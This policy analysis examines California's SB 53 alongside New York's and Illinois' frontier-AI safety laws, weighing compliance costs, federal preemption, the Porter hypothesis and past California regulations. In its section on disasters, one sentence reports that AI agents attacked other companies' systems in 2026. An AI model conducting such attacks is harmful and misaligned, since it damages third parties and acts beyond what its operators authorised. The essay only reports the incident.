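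California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, and Illinois' audit may also partly fill that gap. A developer will probably use one framework for all three states, so the Illinois auditor will in effect check the same promises it made to California. California's attorney general will be able to read the published report without paying for or requiring an audit.

### Small firms and foreign rivals

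The frontier laws largely spare small firms. A company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under them. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has only basic reporting duties and does not have to register or pay for an audit. The warning that a patchwork of state laws crushes start-ups is therefore weak when applied to these three laws.

New York's law also covers foreign developers if their models operate even partly in the state. The state would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese company with no American assets, so American developers do face a disadvantage, but differences among state laws add little to it. In the cost model, two extra similar laws would cost a developer $2 million a year, or 0.2 percent of a single billion-dollar training run. Even if fees and other additions raised that to $10 million, a developer's spending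 on chips and salaries would matter far more to its position against Chinese rivals.

CCIA has published a much larger estimate. Its chief economist calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers every kind of state AI law, so it doesn't show that safety reports by a handful of developers are expensive.

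### More than a thousand bills

People who want Congress to override state law often cite the number of state AI bills. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told members of Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, cited about 1,200 bills in 2026 and said the states were going in "fifty different directions". Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the number under consideration that year at more than 1,500.

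Most state AI bills never become law. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) uses figures from the tracking firm MultiState, which counted 1,136 AI bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, but only 26, or about 2 percent of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies. CCIA counted 131 enacted laws that year, and Goodwin cites a Stanford report that counted 150. The trackers presumably differ about what counts as an AI law.

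Hayden also examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025. Some are budgets, including one that funds the use of AI against invasive species. One of the largest groups, with 82 laws in 38 states, deals with deepfakes. He found that 33 laws in 12 states regulated AI developers or companies that deploy AI. This may be an undercount, since MultiState found 26 in 2025 alone and Hayden lists 69 consumer protection laws among the 276. But even twice as many would be a small fraction of the thousand bills that opponents of state regulation cite.

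Only three of the enacted laws are frontier safety laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both from 2025, and an Illinois law from 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a Utah legislator who withdrew a similar bill in 2026 plans to reintroduce it.

Frontier developers still have to obey laws on other subjects, some of which do differ in ways that affect the product. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide mental health services, including those offered through AI. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and follow rules on advertising and user data. A company with a therapy chatbot therefore faces a conflicting duty in the model's sense, because it could offer the chatbot in Utah but might have to block or redesign it in Illinois.

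Schruers' example of contradictory state rules also comes from outside frontier safety. He pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Such differences may multiply, because chatbots were the most active area of state AI law in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, up from two in 2025. If those laws apply to every provider, a small chatbot company has no equivalent of SB 53's $500 million threshold to spare it most of the cost. The best evidence for the patchwork argument therefore comes from consumer laws, which would remain in place if SB 53 were repealed.

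### Will the states stay close together?

New York's law nearly placed a much greater burden on developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Hochul's amendments replaced that version with definitions and duties taken largely from SB 53, and she said the result was a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which sponsors who wanted stronger safeguards had resisted. The two states' laws are therefore similar because of a negotiation, and another governor might not insist on that similarity.

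Each later state has also added requirements. New York added fees, which according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* appeared in neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill. Illinois then adopted registration and fees of its own, made registration yearly and added the audit. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats this copying as the problem, because it spreads mandates that the think tank considers misguided. But copying also keeps *s* low. If every state wrote its frontier law from scratch, there might be fewer such laws, but complying with each one would cost more.

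The existing laws could also diverge without new legislation. New York's office can write regulations and may consider extra reports, for example on what a developer does after a serious incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If California changed its 10^26 threshold and the other two states did not, a developer would have to work out separately which of its models each state covered. Ziosi notes that California has not yet settled how detailed safety frameworks should be. A developer could still write one framework for the most demanding state, unless one state required it to publish details that another told it to withhold.

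### Deferring to federal rules

SB 53 includes a way to reduce duplication with federal law. In the California Legislature's final text, it works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must deal with catastrophic risk, and its rules on incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
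2. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. The developer then meets California's incident reporting duty by complying with the federal one, even if the federal standard does not require a report to California. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks Californian law.
4. If the standard no longer qualifies, the office must revoke the designation.

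This would save a developer from preparing two reports on one incident, but the developer would still have to publish the safety framework and transparency reports that California requires. New York copied the mechanism but also requires the developer to send the state a copy of any federal report at the same time. Illinois' version is broader, according to Latham & Watkins, because complying with an equivalent federal standard could count as complying with the entire state law.

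The mechanism has little to apply to yet, because Congress has not passed an incident reporting law for frontier developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. A review before release would not qualify on its own, because it is not an incident reporting standard. But a guidance document could qualify, so California would not have to wait for Congress if a federal agency published suitable reporting standards.

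SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. This removes one possible source of contradictory duties, which may matter to companies that supply the armed forces.

### One state's rule for the whole country

Developers usually release the same model everywhere, so they are likely to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national compliance standard. If so, a developer doesn't pay for three separate safety programmes, and the patchwork argument is much weaker.

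But voters in other states had no part in writing that standard. Thierer objects that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". From 2028 his complaint will also apply to Illinois, which will decide how developers based in California must arrange their audits. Perault and Ramaswamy make a related constitutional argument that Congress's failure to act does not give states the authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws. The Supreme Court's ruling on Proposition 12 makes that argument hard to win in court, but the political objection remains.

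However, a developer's costs do not depend on whether Congress or Illinois wrote the rule it follows. The complaints that state laws conflict and that one state is setting national policy also weaken each other, because companies do not face fifty different sets of rules if one strict state sets the standard for everyone.

Congress could address both complaints by passing a national law, but a bipartisan bill shows how hard that is. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would leave more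 protective state laws in place.

A federal law that set minimum requirements could replace the weaker state laws, but Illinois could probably keep its audit requirement and other states could add duties of their own. A federal law that barred states from going further would end the patchwork of state laws, but it would also stop states from responding to new dangers before Congress did. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said of the bill's proposed three-year limit on state rules that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

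In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties agree that Washington should oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states keep their powers to protect consumers, workers and children. That division would leave catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53, largely to the federal government and chatbot laws to the states. Companies would no longer face a patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk, where compliance costs least, but they would still face one on chatbots, where they have the most reason to complain.

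## Can safety rules make an AI industry more competitive?

Safety rules could make an AI industry more competitive, but SB 53 probably does little for California's. It requires large developers to publish information that most of them already published voluntarily, so it can add little trust or innovation. It is most useful for stopping companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments.

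### What supporters claimed

Some supporters claimed only that regulation would not harm the industry. Newsom says in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the state can regulate AI while the industry "continues to thrive", which could be true even if SB 53 had no economic effect. Wiener had gone further in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, calling innovation and safety "complementary". The Carnegie Endowment also denied that the choice between innovation and regulation is zero-sum, but asked supporters to state how much they were willing to burden developers.

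Safety rules might help an industry in at least six ways:

- **Trust:** customers buy more AI when they trust it.
- **A common floor:** if every large developer has to take precautions, careless companies cannot undercut careful ones.
- **Legal certainty:** companies invest more readily when they know their duties.
- **An early standard:** other governments copy the first law, so companies that already follow it have less to change.
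- **Avoiding a backlash:** preventing one disaster spares the industry much harsher rules.
- **Public computing:** CalCompute would give researchers and small firms computing power they cannot afford.

### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have studied a similar claim about environmental rules since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict rules often help companies compete. He reasoned that pollution is often wasted material, so a company forced to pollute less may discover a cheaper way to make its product.

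In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2011), Ambec, Cohen and colleagues distinguish three versions of Porter's idea. The weak version is that well-designed regulation prompts innovation, whether or not the company gains overall. The strong version is that this innovation often saves the company more than the regulation costs. The narrow version is that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

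Suppose a rule costs a factory $10 million a year, and the factory responds by inventing a process that saves $4 million a year. This fits the weak version but not the strong one, because the factory is still $6 million a year worse off.

Critics asked why a company would need a law to make it adopt a profitable process. One answer is that managers put off investments that cost money now and pay later. Another is that rivals can copy an invention, so each company spends too little on research unless all of them have to spend more. The second could apply to AI safety, because if one developer invents a better test for dangerous capabilities, its competitors may use it for free.

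The table gives some of the main results, which come from Ambec and colleagues, the policy brief *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014), and the OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis*.

| What researchers compared | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution-control costs and research spending | 1% higher costs went with 0.15% more research spending, but no significant change in total patents | Ambec and colleagues |
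| Nearly 1.2 million observations of US factories, 1972–93 | Productivity was 4.8% lower at polluting plants in strictly regulated counties | *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* |
| Oil refineries in Los Angeles and elsewhere in the US | Los Angeles refineries were more productive despite stricter rules, after a temporary fall | *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* |
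| 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, with time lags | Productivity fell in the first year, but gains by the fourth more than made up for it | Ambec and colleagues |
| More than 4,000 companies in seven countries | Rules prompted profitable innovation, but their net effect on business performance was negative | Ambec and colleagues |
| Over a million observations of firms in 11 countries, 2000–09 | The most productive fifth of firms gained and the least productive half lost | OECD |

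The evidence for the weak version is fairly good, especially for patents on environmental technology. The strong version has much less support. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), concludes that the benefits of innovation do not appear large enough to outweigh the costs to regulated companies. It also finds that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity is small compared with general trends in production.

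Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, analysed over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, although positive effects were more common for states, regions and countries than for individual firms or industries. They consider these results consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. But rules that had no effect on competitiveness would also produce mostly insignificant results.

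This research gives little support to predictions of an exodus from California, either. The largest job losses in the 2014 brief come from a study of the US Clean Air Act, which found that strictly regulated counties lost around 590,000 jobs relative to other counties over 15 years. That was 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment, and some of the work may have moved to counties with lighter rules. A factory could avoid the stricter rules by moving, but an AI developer that leaves California still has to follow SB 53 if it keeps its customers there.

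### Does this evidence apply to a transparency law?

Porter and his co-author Claas van der Linde thought good regulation should leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement and create as little uncertainty as possible. SB 53 meets the first condition by letting developers choose their own safety standards, but does badly on the second because they can later loosen them. SB 1047 would have put more pressure on developers to improve, but it was much less certain what its duty of reasonable care required.

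Porter's main mechanism also fits SB 53 poorly. Cutting pollution may save a factory fuel or chemicals, but publishing a safety framework does not reduce the number of chips a developer uses. Writing the framework might reveal a gap in the developer's testing, though companies that already had a framework would probably learn little.

The closest environmental precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, a US federal programme that requires factories to publish how much of each listed chemical they release. On average, companies lost market value on the day the first figures came out. Studies cited by Ambec and colleagues found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most, and that further cuts raised the value of intangible assets such as reputation. Disclosure alone can therefore change what companies do, and investors may reward the improvement.

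SB 53 is likely to have a smaller effect. The inventory gave investors new figures that they could compare across companies, whereas much of what SB 53 requires was already public. Each developer also writes its framework in its own terms, so nobody can rank Google and OpenAI on a common measure of risk. Any benefits might also take time to appear. If SB 53 followed the same pattern as the rules in Quebec, its gains would not outweigh the initial losses until 2028 or 2029. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast.

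### Would customers buy more AI?

The Working Group of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 compared AI to over-the-counter medicines. The group wrote that makers of these medicines benefit from clear standards and from consumers' confidence in government protection (Bommasani et al.).

They also cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians about generative AI, in which 48 percent felt worried or pessimistic and 38 percent felt optimistic or excited. Trust therefore has plenty of room to grow, but the survey is weak evidence that SB 53 would increase it. Respondents' concerns included jobs and the economy, which a framework for preventing catastrophes does not address. The survey also measured how people felt about the technology, not whether they bought it.

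Researchers could get better evidence by asking companies why they chose or rejected an AI supplier. They could also check whether a developer gained more sales or investment after publishing a safety framework than a developer that changed nothing. Wiener's letter and Newsom's announcement cite no research of either kind, so their claim about trust remains a plausible guess.

The comparison with medicines also depends on somebody checking the product. The Working Group itself warned that transparency is not enough without independent verification, citing tobacco companies' distortion of the evidence about smoking. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and quality checks, and doubts that the California law is enough. A hospital choosing an AI model under SB 53 can read the developer's promises, but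 the law gives it no independent confirmation that the developer keeps them. Illinois' annual audits, which begin in 2028, may do more to build trust.

### Can SB 53 stop careful companies from being undercut?

Anthropic argued for a common floor when it endorsed SB 53. An invented example shows how the problem arises. Two developers each spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A developer that stops testing saves this money and, by releasing its models earlier, takes $50 million of profit from its rival if the rival keeps testing. Each company that stops also damages public trust, which costs each developer $40 million. The table shows one developer's gain or loss compared with a world in which both keep testing.

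| | Rival keeps testing | Rival stops testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps testing | $0 | −$90 million |
| Developer stops testing | +$30 million | −$60 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $30 million better off if it stops testing. The rival faces the same choice, so both stop, and each is $60 million worse off than if both had continued. A law requiring both to test would therefore make both richer. This is the best theoretical case that regulation can help an industry, and it does not depend on anyone inventing a cheaper process.

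SB 53 does not go that far, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer rewrite it and publish a justification within 30 days. If the developer violates the framework instead, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would barely reduce a $30 million gain.

The law does make it harder to cut safety work in secret. Before SB 53, a company could let a voluntary commitment lapse and hope nobody noticed. Now it has to announce the change or break the law. In the example, if customers and employees learned that a developer had stopped testing and their reaction cost it more than $30 million, it would do better to keep testing. But this works only if customers or employees care about safety and somebody discovers broken promises. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, even Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

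### Lawsuits, copied standards and disasters

The Working Group also expected clear rules to protect companies from litigation. When a new technology injures people and its makers have disclosed little about safety, victims sue and courts set the rules afterwards. In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The group argued in its report that developers with good, independently verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

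SB 53 offers only part of this protection. It specifies which documents a developer must publish but not how safe its models must be, so a developer could file everything on time and still face a negligence claim. Its framework might help it show that it took care, but would help the person suing if the developer had ignored it. The tobacco example also exaggerates the value of disclosure, because those companies were selling a product they knew was deadly.

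Other states, including New York and Illinois, have copied SB 53. CSIS sees signs of consensus on safety frameworks, which also appear in international rules and a possible federal bill. California's developers benefit because they can reuse work they have already done. But this gives them little advantage over rivals in other states, because SB 53 covers them too.

An early rule can also create an industry that sells what companies need to comply with it. Ambec and colleagues report that strict limits on air pollutants led to many more patents on pollution controls in the United States, Germany and Japan. But inventors in each country also built on earlier foreign patents, so some of the benefit of acting first went to countries that acted later. In AI, the comparable business would be testing and auditing models. Lawmakers removed SB 53's audit requirement, which would have guaranteed a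 market for Californian auditors. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their co-authors write in *Trust but Verify* that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

The argument about disasters depends on how likely SB 53 is to prevent one. Suppose five large developers each spend $20 million a year on compliance, and a disaster would lead to laws that cost the industry $50 billion. SB 53 would then pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that publishing safety frameworks achieves it.

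Events in 2026 support only half of the argument. After AI agents attacked other companies' systems, Newsom ordered plans for stricter rules, which fits the prediction of a backlash. But SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the attacks.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Sceptics reply that established companies welcome regulation because it burdens new competitors. The 2014 brief gives an example from the cement industry. The 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act did not raise the running costs of existing plants, but they added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new one, which had to pass strict environmental certification and testing. Existing producers became more competitive because they were harder to challenge, but the industry as a whole did not become more efficient.

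SB 1047 could have had a similar effect on start-ups, because it had no revenue threshold. If compliance had cost a new company $20 million, its first $100 million training run would have cost 20 percent more.

SB 53 mostly favors start-ups over large AI companies, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Some of the trade groups that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded as opponents complained that the bill regulated small developers too lightly. Companies that expected SB 53 to protect them from start-ups would have had little reason to oppose it.

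The threshold could still disadvantage a company that has just passed it. If compliance costs $20 million, a developer with slightly over $500 million in revenue would spend about 4 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.2 percent. This disadvantage is real but unlikely to stop a company from growing, because at a profit margin of 50 percent, $40 million of additional revenue would cover the cost.

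Incumbents could also benefit if SB 53 succeeds in building trust. If hospitals and banks come to expect a detailed safety framework from every supplier, a start-up may have to write one to win their business, even though the law's revenue threshold exempts it. The threshold protects small firms less as customers place more value on these documents.

### CalCompute

CalCompute is the part of SB 53 that could most directly help new companies compete. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said CalCompute would widen access to computing infrastructure that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control. In his announcement, Newsom listed it as the law's contribution to innovation.

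For now, the law provides only for a plan, and only if the legislature funds it. A consortium of 14 unpaid members would design the cluster. Its report to the legislature would be due by 1 January 2027 and would include a cost estimate, possible funding sources and rules on who could use the cluster. The consortium would then dissolve.

The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says on its page *What the Consortium Does* that nobody can form the consortium until lawmakers approve the money. In May 2026, less than eight months before the consortium's report was due, the group was still campaigning for that funding, according to its website. Even a finished plan would not give a start-up any computing power, because the state would still have to find the money to build and run the cluster.

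## Did earlier California rules drive technology companies out?

Earlier California rules seldom drove technology companies out of the state, but they sometimes drove out a particular activity or product. Wiener made a broader claim in his August 2024 *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, writing that predictions of companies leaving had "consistently proven false" and citing the state's privacy law as an example. But Uber moved its self-driving tests to Arizona in 2016 because of a California permit rule. In other disputes, companies won a concession, so nobody found out whether they would otherwise have left.

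### The privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 began as a ballot initiative. Facebook, Google, Verizon, Comcast and AT&T each gave $200,000 to fight it, according to Government Technology. A trade group for Silicon Valley employers and another for health insurers wrote that it "threatens the economy of California", IVN's *Silicon Valley, Health Insurers Say Privacy Measure a "Direct Threat To California"* (2018) reports. Legislators then offered to pass their own privacy bill if the backers withdrew the initiative, and passed the bill unanimously that June.

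The law lets Californians find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It originally covered companies that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 people, households or devices, or earned half their revenue from selling data. A company with Californian customers could not escape these duties by moving its offices.

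The attorney general's office commissioned an economic assessment of the regulations under the law. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) estimated that initial compliance with the whole law would cost about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's annual output. The trade group TechNet quoted this figure and said the law would put California businesses at a disadvantage to companies that did not operate in the state.

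The $55 billion was a rough upper bound. The researchers assumed that 75 percent of all California businesses would have to comply. They took the compliance costs from a survey of companies with at least 500 employees, although nearly 99 percent of the state's businesses are smaller. They assigned $2 million to each of the largest businesses and $50,000 to each of the smallest. The state had 9,858 businesses with more than 500 employees, which would account for less than $20 billion. The other $35 billion or more came from smaller firms, for which the researchers had no reliable data.

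They also estimated that the attorney general's regulations would cost between $467 million and $16.5 billion over ten years. Both ends work out to about $30,000 per company, so the uncertainty was almost entirely about how many companies the law covered.

The assessment predicted that any competitive disadvantage would be small, because national companies often find it easier to apply California's rules everywhere and most large competitors from other states also sell in California. It identified a greater risk for small firms, which would find compliance harder to afford. *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, a study of companies that make voice AI, gives another reason for concern about small firms. In its model, the law most harms sophisticated firms with few customers, because they cannot collect enough data themselves and have to trade for it.

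Google and Facebook (now Meta) kept their headquarters in California, and voters strengthened the law in 2020, but this supports Wiener less than he implied. The trade groups quoted here warned of damage to the economy and to competition, not of companies leaving. A company can stay in a state and still lose money because of its laws, so their staying doesn't show whether the warnings were right. And the 2018 warning was about the initiative, which never reached the ballot.

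### Net neutrality

Wiener also wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for special treatment. Providers warned that it would discourage investment and raise prices. The federal government and the providers' trade groups sued, and California did not enforce the law until a judge let it take effect in 2021.

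Internet providers could hardly leave California, because their cables and customers were there. But AT&T, which had let some companies pay to exempt their videos from customers' data limits, ended that scheme nationwide in March 2021 and blamed California's net neutrality law. Supporters of net neutrality had wanted to stop such schemes, so they would count this as a success, but it is still a documented case of a California rule removing a product.

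### Uber and Lyft's threat to suspend service

AB 5, which took effect in January 2020, made it harder for companies to classify workers as independent contractors, who lack employees' rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay. Uber and Lyft kept classifying their drivers as contractors, and in August a judge ordered them to stop. Uber's chief executive said the company would probably have to suspend service in California for several months while it reorganized. Lyft announced it would shut down there at midnight on 20 August. An appeals court postponed the order hours before the deadline, and neither company suspended service.

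In November, nearly 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 22, which let app-based drivers remain contractors but gave them some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies had spent about $200 million on the campaign.

Moving to Texas would not have helped Uber, because its drivers would still have worked in California. Its only credible threat was to withdraw from the California market, and that would have been expensive. The state accounted for about 9 percent of Uber's worldwide bookings before the pandemic and about 16 percent of Lyft's rides in 2020.

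Uber and Lyft's conduct elsewhere gives mixed evidence about whether they were bluffing. In 2016 both companies left Austin, Texas, after voters there refused to repeal a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. They returned a year later, when the state overrode the city's rule. But after Uber lost a similar employment case in the United Kingdom in 2021, it stayed and gave its drivers a minimum wage and holiday pay. A temporary shutdown in California was therefore plausible, but a permanent one was much less so.

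Because of AB 5, Californians did lose some work that companies could easily send elsewhere. Vox Media, for example, ended its contracts with about 200 freelance sports writers in the state shortly before the law took effect.

### Self-driving cars and trucks

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a state testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. It would have required Uber to report crashes and how often a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that its cars did not need a permit because a person monitored them constantly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day, Uber sent its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticised California's bureaucracy.

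The case is awkward for supporters of SB 53, because Uber left over a rule that cost little to comply with and consisted partly of disclosure requirements. But Uber moved only a small fleet of test cars, kept its headquarters in San Francisco and obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the state, and the company closed its Arizona programme that May.

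The industry later grew in both states. Waymo, based in Mountain View, California, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. California did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Arizona therefore led by almost three years in putting the technology into use, but Waymo, the leading company, did not move there.

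California lost more ground in driverless trucks. The state did not allow companies to test heavy ones, and it did not publish draft rules that could change this until 2024, the Los Angeles Times reports. Aurora, a self-driving company based in Pittsburgh, began commercial driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Texas also has busy freight routes and mild weather, so California's rule was not the only reason to start there, but no company could have offered the same service in California.

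### The ban on non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining or starting a rival company for some time after leaving a job. California courts have refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. This gives companies that want to use them a reason to employ their engineers in another state, so one might have expected the rule to weaken California's technology industry.

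Several researchers think California's ban on non-compete agreements helped its technology industry rather than driving companies out. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that the ban helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. Engineers in California could change jobs freely and took their knowledge with them. Each company risked losing staff but could also hire from its rivals.

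Later evidence supports part of this argument. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than the average for their sample. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved often, which suggests that state law mattered. But the study did not find the same pattern in Silicon Valley's other industries, which the ban also covers.

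Michigan made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, which created something closer to an experiment. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states. A later study by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's inventors also became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. Restricting employers' use of non-competes therefore helped those states attract skilled people.

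California's ban on noncompete agreements cannot by itself explain Silicon Valley's success, since North Dakota has a similar ban and no comparable industry. The ban is also a weak precedent for SB 53. Under the ban, a company can't stop its engineers from joining competitors, but it can hire its competitors' engineers, and a safety law offers no such benefit. The ban also isn't an example of a false prediction that technology companies would leave, because legislators adopted it long before the industry existed.

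### Why a count of false predictions is misleading

Companies moved activities out of California most readily when a rule applied to something done in the state and they could do it elsewhere.

| Rule | What it applied to | Could the activity move? | Concession before a test? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Companies with Californian customers | Offices could, customers could not | Partly: a bill replaced the initiative | Google and Facebook stayed |
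| Net neutrality | Internet service in California | No | No, but lawsuits delayed it | Providers stayed; AT&T ended one product |
| AB 5 | Work done in California | Not for taxi rides | Yes: a court delay, then Proposition 22 | Uber and Lyft never suspended service |
| Car testing permits | Cars on Californian roads | Yes | No | Uber moved its tests, then obtained a permit |
| Limits on driverless trucks | Trucks on Californian roads | Yes | Not before companies chose Texas | Commercial service began in Texas |
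| Ban on non-competes | Workers in California | Yes | No | The technology industry grew |

A developer that left California but kept its customers there would still have to meet most of the duties in SB 1047 and SB 53, so the privacy law is a closer precedent than the rules on self-driving vehicles.

The column on concessions shows a problem with Wiener's argument. Politicians are more likely to give way to threats they believe. If they can judge threats even slightly better than chance, they will weaken or abandon many of the laws that would have driven companies away. The laws they pass unchanged will then include an unusually high share that companies were bluffing about.

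Suppose that companies make 100 threats to leave, each over a different bill, and that 20 are genuine and 80 are bluffs. Legislators give way to 15 of the genuine threats and 25 of the bluffs, and pass the other 60 bills. Five companies leave and 55 stay. Someone who checks only the laws that passed will conclude that 92 percent of the threats were bluffs, although the true share was 80 percent. A legislator who relied on the higher figure would underestimate the chance that the next threat is genuine.

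A concession does not show that the threat was genuine, either. In this example, 25 of the 40 concessions went to companies that would have stayed anyway. A 2024 dispute over payments for news is similarly ambiguous, because nobody knows whether Google would have removed links to Californian news sites for everyone. California legislators were considering a bill to make Google and Meta pay news outlets for their content, and Google tested removing the links for some users in the state. Legislators shelved the bill in return for a deal under which Google and the state would spend $250 million over five years. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a fraction of what the bill could have cost the companies.

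The evidence on AI laws has the same problem, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. The most informative cases are those in which voters or officials did not give way. Austin's voters and California's motor vehicle department held firm against Uber, and it left both times, although it later came back. Internet providers and Google's advertising business had much more to lose by leaving California, and they stayed.

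### The headquarters moves of 2020 and 2021

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Oracle and Tesla all announced that they would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but none of them blamed a technology law. HPE, which sells computing equipment to businesses, announced its move from San Jose to the Houston area in December 2020. Oracle, a database company, announced a move from Redwood City to Austin the same month, and the carmaker Tesla followed in October 2021.

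HPE cited its business needs, lower costs and employees' preferences about working arrangements, according to The Independent. The Texas Governor's Office said in *Governor Abbott Announces Hewlett Packard Enterprise Global Headquarters Relocation To Texas* (2020) that HPE already had more than 2,600 employees in Houston. Nobody lost a job because of the move, and employees could choose whether to relocate. HPE planned to bring several hundred jobs from other Bay Area sites to San Jose. It wrote in *Deeper in the heart of Texas* (2020) that San Jose would remain a centre for innovation and become the headquarters of its networking business, Aruba. Oracle said it wanted to give employees more flexibility about where they worked, and it also kept offices in California.

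Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to leave California in 2020 over a pandemic order, a local lockdown that stopped production at the company's factory in Fremont. The county let the factory reopen within days, but Tesla moved its headquarters anyway. By the time he announced the move, Musk was talking about the limited room to grow in the Bay Area, expensive housing and employees' long commutes, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Tesla will move its headquarters from California to Austin, Texas* (2021).

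CleanTechnica's *10 Top Takeaways From The 2021 Tesla Shareholder Meeting* (2021) reports that he also said this was "not a matter of Tesla leaving California" and that he intended to increase Fremont's output by 50 percent. In 2022 Tesla had 47,000 employees in California, more than a third of its total, according to CleanTechnica (2023). In February 2023 it opened a global headquarters for engineering and AI in Palo Alto, which the California Governor's Office celebrated in *Governor Newsom Welcomes New Tesla Global Engineering and AI HQ in California* (2023). Much of Tesla's technical work was still in the state after its legal and corporate centre had moved.

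In July 2024, less than a month before Wiener's letter, Musk said he would move SpaceX and X to Texas because Newsom had signed a bill about schools and pupils' gender identity. That law placed no duties on either company, so the case shows that a chief executive's politics can affect where a company is based, but not that regulating an industry drives it out.

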